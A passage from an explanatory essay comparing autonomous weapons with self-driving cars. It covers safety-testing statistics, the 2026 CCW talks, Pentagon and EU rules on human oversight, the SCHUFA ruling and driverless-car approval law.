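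This reply assumes that the army using the weapon is fighting a just war, but at most one side in any war is. Dombrovszki answers that an unjust attack is wrong whatever weapon the army uses, and that moral theories should assume people will follow the rules. Nobody would legalise theft, he says, just because people steal. But people still lock their doors even though theft is illegal. Similarly, governments deciding which weapons to develop have to consider what armies will probably do with them, including armies that break the rules.

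A machine's purpose is also a poor guide to how many people it kills. A Phalanx gun that shoots only at missiles can work as intended for years without killing anyone. Cars are made for travel, yet crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, according to Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026).

A machine's purpose affects what counts as improving it. A perfect car would never hit anybody, so manufacturers, passengers and pedestrians all want fewer collisions. A perfect weapon for hunting soldiers would kill every soldier the army sent it after. A better camera might stop it from mistaking a farmer for a soldier, but might also help it kill a conscript who would otherwise have escaped. Somebody therefore has to decide which deaths count as failures before anyone can measure how safe such a weapon is.

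### Shared rules and deliberate deception

People on the road share a set of rules, and a person who is a pedestrian one day may be a passenger the next. A society can therefore justify the risks of driving, at least roughly, to the people who face them. An army can't justify the risks of its weapons in this way to civilians on the other side, who gain nothing from those weapons.

The contrast between war and driving is less sharp than it sounds, because opposing soldiers are bound by the same laws of war and drivers often ignore traffic laws. Land Line's *Waymo investagated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal crash investigators' finding that six vehicles, including a Waymo taxi, drove past a stopped school bus in Austin one morning in January 2026 while its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out.

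Still, none of those drivers wanted to hit a child. Even two drivers who dislike each other will signal clearly at a junction because both want to avoid a crash, whereas enemy soldiers deceive each other because they want opposite results.

People can trick cars too. A robber who knows that a driverless taxi always brakes for pedestrians can stop one by stepping in front of it. And some military targets are very hard to hide. An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, so a crew that switches it off to avoid a Harpy has already given the attacker much of what he wanted. But a guerrilla can take off his uniform and fight just as well. Deception is therefore a much bigger problem for weapons that target people than for those that target a signal the enemy needs.

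### Stopping the car and holding fire

A self-driving car can usually stop when it can't determine what to do. In Austin, a Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. According to Land Line, it then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the taxi drove on past the stop arms. The human check failed, but there was time for one, and waiting for the answer did almost no harm. A ship's crew facing a missile doesn't have that time and may die if it holds fire.

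This contrast has exceptions on both sides. A stalled taxi can delay an ambulance, and a drone that holds fire on a fuel tank today can usually attack it tomorrow. Holding fire has the most serious consequences with interceptors, which are among the least controversial autonomous weapons, and usually the least serious with drones that search for targets, which people fear most.

### Regulators, secrecy and rivals

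On 6 November 2026, the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's December 2025 recall had stopped its taxis from driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, the regulator said that most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the new software was fully in place. Better driving software alone might not have prevented the January incident in Austin, because a person gave the wrong answer. An outside body with legal powers is now checking Waymo's repair, but victims of a faulty drone cannot expect a similar check.

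But oversight of cars has large gaps. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, explains that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate how often those companies' cars crash per mile.

The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate crash reports, then judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The result is valuable because Waymo didn't do the analysis, although it did supply the mileage.

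Armies keep far more secret than carmakers do, but their enemies reveal some of it. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured drones have told the public more about Russia's targeting software than Russia has. An enemy inspects weapons thoroughly, but it is obviously biased and can't make an army recall a faulty one. Competition is also harsher in war, since a company that holds back an unready car loses customers, while an army that holds back a weapon may fear losing the war.

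| Proposed difference | Best counterexample | What is left of it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing is the weapon's purpose but the car's failure | An anti-missile gun normally kills nobody | Everyone agrees what a safer car is, but not what a better weapon is |
| Road users share rules and benefits | Soldiers share the laws of war, and drivers break traffic laws | Almost nobody on the road wants a collision |
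| Opponents deceive weapons on purpose | A robber can trick a taxi, and a radar has to transmit | A serious problem for weapons that target people |
| A car can stop safely | Stalled taxis block ambulances, and a drone can spare a fuel tank | Strong for missile defence, weak for planned attacks |
| Car makers face regulators and publish data | Most companies don't publish their miles, and enemies examine captured drones | No outsider can make an army fix its weapons |

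Every difference in the table has exceptions, so none is the single distinguishing feature that Dombrovszki asks critics to find. But that test is very demanding. A kitchen knife and a rifle can both kill, and both have innocent uses, yet it is reasonable to regulate the rifle more strictly because it is more dangerous in several ways. An autonomous weapon used to target people in a city has all five disadvantages, while a self-driving taxi usually has none, so it isn't a double standard to worry more about the weapon.

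### The 275-million-mile test

Perhaps the most important difference is how much people can find out about the machine before trusting it. A self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more people per mile than American drivers do. That distance is roughly three divided by the human death rate per mile. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. The required distance has hardly changed since, because the paper used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the estimated rate for 2025 was 1.10.

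In 2016 this seemed hopeless, since Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered only about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It is still not close to passing the test, because the 275 million mile figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, and each death raises the distance required.

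| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Somebody also has to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Leaving out such deaths would be unfair to human drivers, whose rate includes deaths that were someone else's fault. But a careless count can also be unfair to driverless cars. Suppose two ordinary cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has been in a crash after 100 miles. As Waymo points out, comparing the rate at which driverless cars are involved in crashes with the one-per-200-miles figure would make them look twice as dangerous as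 they are.

Measuring the death rate precisely is even harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, and safer cars would need even more.

Researchers concluded that test driving alone could never prove self-driving cars safe in advance, and that developers would need other methods. One is to count serious injuries as well as deaths, because they are more common. By Waymo's count, its cars have had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in them. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.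 The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and the company ran it itself, but it started from real crashes that others had already recorded.

### What would a mile be for a weapon?

Getting a large enough sample looks much easier for weapons. By the same rule, an army that carried out 300 strikes without a mistake could show with 95% confidence that fewer than one strike in 100 hits the wrong target. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 such strikes. A country in a major war could carry out that many very quickly, so the number of strikes isn't the obstacle.

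Strikes may not be the right thing to count. Suppose a drone flies 1,000 missions, carries out strikes on 100 of them and hits civilians five times. Its error rate is 0.5% per mission but 5% per strike. If the army adds another 1,000 flights on which the drone finds nothing, the rate per mission falls to 0.25%, although each strike is just as likely to hit civilians as before. Miles work reasonably well for cars because both the danger to other people and the benefit to passengers tend to grow with distance. No unit tracks both danger and benefit for weapons, since one strike may end a siege and the next hundred may achieve nothing.

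A bigger difficulty is knowing which strikes were mistakes. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, investigators had video from the car and from a school's surveillance camera. Land Line reports that they established that she had got out of a vehicle in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, that the taxi was doing 17 miles an hour, and that her injuries were minor. Outsiders can examine many other crashes too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 reports of crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

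After a drone strike, investigators may never identify the dead, who may lie under a collapsed building in territory the attacker doesn't control. Even if investigators learn a person's name, they may also need to know whether that person was fighting at the time to judge whether he was a legitimate target. That question doesn't arise when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian.

Undetected errors can invalidate this calculation. An army might carry out 300 strikes and record no errors, but if its investigators would discover only one wrongful strike in five, it can conclude only that fewer than 5% of the strikes were wrongful, rather than fewer than 1%. To conclude that fewer than 1% were wrongful, it would need 1,500 strikes without a recorded error. To make this correction, the army has to know what share of its errors it finds, which requires somebody else to look for the ones it missed.

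Autonomous weapons also lack a human baseline. For cars, the IIHS researchers could use about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years, but nobody has a comparable count of how often soldiers attack the wrong people. Arkin's standard, that a robot should do better than the average soldier, sounds reasonable but is therefore very hard to apply.

Evidence about how an autonomous weapon performed in one war may not apply to the next, because the next war will be different. Evidence about self-driving cars in one city doesn't always apply in another either. In Waymo's data, human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. But a taxi company can enter a new city slowly, with employees behind the wheel, and leave if the cars do badly. An army often can't choose where it fights next, or against whom.

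An autonomous weapon's success also changes the conditions it operates in, because people adapt to it. People in Zaporizhzhia propped up plastic sheets to hide propane tanks from drones, and soldiers have even more reason to find a weapon's weaknesses. A perfect record over 3,000 strikes may be mostly due to the enemy not yet having worked out how to fool the weapon.

There is a good argument for deploying self-driving cars before they are perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* points out that widespread use would give them more miles to learn from, so they would become safer sooner. The argument is much less convincing for weapons, because engineers can learn only from mistakes that come to light, and the enemy is learning at the same time.

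Some weapons tests are still informative. Engineers can check on a test range whether a drone stays inside its boundaries, obeys an order to abort, or recognises a tank in fog. They can also test an interceptor's sensors against real missiles, whose behaviour is limited by physics. But they can't stage a realistic surrender by someone who believes he is about to die.

### Cases that blur the line

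In most respects, interceptors that shoot only at missiles or drones are more like a car's automatic emergency brake than like other weapons. They destroy objects with nobody on board, engineers can test them, and they protect people who have no time to protect themselves. The main danger is that they will mistake an airliner for a missile, so an interceptor is much riskier beside a busy airport than on a ship in an empty sea.

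Weapons aimed at vehicles fall between interceptors and weapons aimed at people. A tank is easy to recognise and has few civilian uses, but it has a crew, so destroying it usually means killing someone. A pickup truck is harder to identify as a military target and has many civilian uses, so it may be carrying a family. A rule that allowed autonomous weapons to attack "vehicles" would cover both, while a rule that allowed attacks only on tanks and radars would exclude most of the hard cases.

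An unarmed supply truck that drives itself to the front belongs to an army, but it has the same purpose as a delivery van. That purpose should not trouble critics of autonomous weapons, but the setting creates a problem that a delivery van rarely has. If the truck always stops for people, the enemy can halt a convoy by sending someone to stand in the road, but if the army programs it to keep going, it may run over a child.

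What a machine targets seems to be a better guide than whether we call it a weapon. A machine that never aims at people avoids most of the objections in principle and is usually easier to test. But the target doesn't settle every question, as police robots show.

In July 2016, Dallas police cornered a gunman who had murdered five officers and killed him with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. Officers controlled the robot, so this was not a fully automated decision. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

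Suppose a police robot could decide for itself when to kill. Its target might be the same as a military drone's, a man with a rifle, but recognising him would not be enough. Soldiers may attack a sleeping enemy fighter, but police may normally kill only when somebody's life is in immediate danger and nothing less will stop the threat. The robot would have to judge whether he was about to shoot, whether he might give up, and whether officers could keep everyone away and wait. Police can often wait, which removes the best excuse for automating the decision. If the robot did kill him, investigators would probably know his name, have video of his last minutes and be able to question everyone who sent the robot.

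## What do laws and military rules require of humans?

If a bank in the European Union uses software to refuse someone a loan, that person can usually insist that a human review the decision, but no treaty requires human review before an autonomous weapon kills someone. Commanders must still obey the law of war, including distinction and proportionality. Governments wrote those rules with human soldiers in mind and never specified how much of the work a machine may do.

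### The Geneva talks

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. The treaty's 128 member states met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to limit machines killing without human control, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. NPR reports that the United States wanted five years of talks on optional guidelines, and that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda.

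Countries at UN talks reached a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, which could be a treaty or a voluntary code. The experts can also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate".

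This is a small step forward. The group's previous mandate was only to "consider and formulate" elements that an instrument might contain (United Nations, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. The process could also end in 2028 with a voluntary code or no agreement.

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one country can block what the other 127 want. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favoured negotiations by September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (about 55%).

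The supporters do much better in the UN General Assembly, where states vote. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, and 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October 2026. But these resolutions are not binding. In an earlier one, the Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish their list of elements "with a view to future negotiations", and they finished the list but could not agree to negotiate.

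### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted its list of elements by consensus in September 2026, after three years of work. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, according to an automatic transcript. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, requires "control and human judgment", and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

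An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Just before the group adopted the final version, the chair stated for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On this reading, a drone that can pick its own targets counts even when its operator picks them.

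The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which means targets that the people planning the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not just a category of targets. The definition therefore doesn't cover the Ukrainian drone that follows a car its pilot has marked, but it does cover the Harpy, which has only a list of radar types.

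What people must do was one of the most contested parts. According to a statement by Human Rights Watch on 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft included four measures:

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks.
- Only a human can change the weapon's targets or mission.
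- People can switch the weapon off or otherwise neutralise it.

Some of this seems to have disappeared by the end of the week. France later listed limits on a system changing its own mission among the missing elements, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human judgment and control. A rule that only humans may change the mission would have been especially useful for governing the AI agents that worry Davidovic, because those agents revise their own goals.

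Human Rights Watch blames the United States, Russia and other states for weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to ethics or to the design and development of weapons, and drops the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The chair's summary mentions a weaker requirement, that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. An army could meet that requirement with a weapon whose general behaviour is well known, even if nobody could explain why it hit one truck and not another.

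Delegations spent a lot of time on small differences in wording. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed a whole paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and would not accept it, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

The phrase "control and human judgment", as delegates quoted it, requires only the judgment to be human, so a state could argue that software may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. It added that "must", wherever it appears in the text, refers only to obligations that each state already has, so the same sentence may require different things of different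 armies.

Campaigners want a stronger standard called "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition, but roughly means that people must understand and direct a weapon's use of force well enough to answer for it. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen. By September the standard was losing support, and one side event listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

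Human control is hard to define partly because its supporters disagree about which cases qualify. A commander who sends a weapon to hunt submarines in an empty stretch of sea for two hours may control it well enough without seeing any target. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would be far clearer, but it would forbid a ship's crew from using a Phalanx in automatic mode, which hardly anyone proposes.

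The ICRC wants to specify the targets as well as the human's role. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and for a rule limiting all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule, which earlier drafts contained, would rule out targeting a civilian bus that soldiers had borrowed. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would get hold of weapons designed to attack people. These limits are easier to check than "meaningful" control, because an inspector can examine a target profile but can't see how carefully somebody thought.

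### For and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are spreading faster than the talks are progressing. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate because they expected open-ended talks to keep stalling while armies bought the weapons. Austria also warned that without shared rules each country would interpret existing law in its own way.

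Russia replies that the existing law of war covers these weapons. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought that autonomy could reduce the harm from attacks. He accepted that humans must keep control but wanted each state to decide how. That condition removes most of what he accepted, because no one can show that a state has broken a rule it defines for itself.

The American position is more persuasive. The US delegate wanted several more years to work out how each existing rule applies to autonomous weapons, with separate groups for legal and technical questions and a voluntary exchange of information about what armies do. A treaty that required "meaningful" control without defining it would only postpone the argument. But the experts have already had 12 years, and in September the United States was one of the states asking for a less specific text. According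 to Reuters, it especially wanted more flexibility on human judgment.

Britain is between the two camps. In September its delegate called for a new mandate with broad support but did not ask for a treaty. A 2022 British policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, though setting the weapon's limits beforehand may meet that requirement.

China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW. In 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that combined several features, including being impossible to stop once started and being able to teach themselves to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

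Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one without the states that object, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. South Africa wants binding rules but argued against moving the talks because it feared that separate forums would deepen the divisions. Most of the world joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would have little direct effect on the war in Ukraine.

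### The Pentagon's rules

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. Weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. Human-supervised guns that defend a ship or base against missiles are exempt from these reviews.

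The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the target profile has exercised some judgment, and the reviewers may decide that this level is appropriate. "Appropriate" can reasonably mean different things for a torpedo and for a drone over a town. But outsiders have no independent standard for judging a weapon, because the Pentagon decides both what the directive requires and whether the weapon complies.

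In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guide to choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg journalists read the document, and NDTV carried their story in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" (a human in the loop) to ones in which AI initiates them while a human monitors (a human on the loop). According to the chapter, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

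The doctrine predicts these systems but does not itself approve any. It also warns against relying too much on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, which the same or a later administration could change without breaking any rule. The official did not define a "critical" decision. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the official meant only modern AI.

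President Trump ordered another revision in June. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. Tan (2026) had argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, for updating the directive's definitions and keeping its general approach. If a new version drops the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive will lose its main requirement about people.

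### Can a supplier set the limit?

For a time, the strictest rule on how the American military could use Anthropic's AI models came from Anthropic itself. The Pentagon used them on its classified networks, including for operations against Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The company also refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

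The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. When the company refused to allow this in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split.

There is a reasonable case against letting a supplier decide this. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and an army can't base its plans on a tool whose conditions might change next year. But Anthropic knows better than any general how often its models fail, and a company doesn't have to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The dispute also shows how little the law required, since Anthropic's condition would have been unnecessary if American rules already prevented the Pentagon from letting the models choose whom to kill.

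A company's limit is weak because it applies only to that company's products, and an army can buy from a competitor or use a model that anyone can download. Nvidia did not sell the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones as weapon parts. Part of Amodei's objection includes the word "yet", so better test results could remove that part.

### Decisions about people in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This can cover a refused loan or job application, but usually not a badly chosen advertisement.

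The exceptions are broad. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person explicitly agrees. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

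The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "approve" and then deny that the decision was solely automated. European regulators have long held that a token check doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court went further, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Without the ruling, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the decision to the lender, which would have been unable to explain how the score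 was calculated.

This is a clever test because it depends on what the human adds, not just on whether a human is present. However, the court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. A lender that follows the score in 99% of cases surely meets the test, but the ruling doesn't establish whether one that follows it in 80% and investigates the rest does too.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output, stop it and stay alert to automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

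Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Experiments with reviewers suggest that telling people about automation bias doesn't guarantee they will resist it.

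These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. The Act exempts military systems, so software that sorts possible targets will not have to meet the human oversight standard required of software that sorts job applications.

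### Approving a car with no driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has allowed an automated driving system to satisfy this requirement while it is driving, as long as it complies with national technical rules and the laws of the country where it operates. A separate UN regulation sets technical standards for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways.

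A 2021 German law allows Level 4 cars in areas that the authorities have approved. No one has to sit in the car, but each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The car might need approval, for example, when it can pass an obstacle only by breaking a traffic rule. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and if the radio link fails, the car must stop safely on its own. Armies at war, by contrast, want their drones to continue to the target when jamming cuts the link.

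The United States has no comparable national approval. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. Federal regulators can investigate and demand a recall afterwards. The states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits and a communication link between each car and remote staff, while Texas and Arizona have generally been more permissive.

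### Rights, duties and certificates

These bodies of law give people different roles. A person refused a loan can ask for a human reviewer, a commander must judge an attack before launching it, and an engineer must show that a car is safe before anyone rides in it.

| Field | Main legal tool | When a human must act | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people in the EU | Rights for the person affected | Often after the decision, if the person asks | How much the reviewer has to add |
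| War | Duties on the attacker | Before the attack | How specific the commander's judgment has to be, and how long it stays valid |
| Driverless cars | Approval or certification of the system | Before the car goes into service, and sometimes remotely | How quickly remote staff must respond, and how many cars each may handle |

Each legal tool suits its field reasonably well. A right to review cannot help someone a missile has already hit, so the law of war has to place duties on the attacker. Certification suits cars because one piece of software makes millions of similar decisions, and insurance can cover the injuries that still occur. A right to review suits loan refusals because each one affects an identifiable person, who can complain and often has the best evidence that the decision was wrong.

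The tools can also be combined. Legal reviews of new weapons are already a kind of certification, although the army that wants the weapon usually conducts them. An independent body could test targeting software as Germany tests cars, at least for behaviour that engineers can reproduce, such as staying inside a boundary and aborting on command.

The SCHUFA test could also be useful in war. Suppose officers approve 990 of every 1,000 targets that a system recommends. A treaty could count the system as the decision-maker, even though an officer signed each decision, and require the army to test and limit it as an autonomous weapon. Armies would then be less tempted to keep a person at the screen only to avoid the rules. But a high approval rate can also mean that the system is good and the officers check it carefully, so inspectors would need to plant wrong targets in exercises and see how many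 the officers reject.
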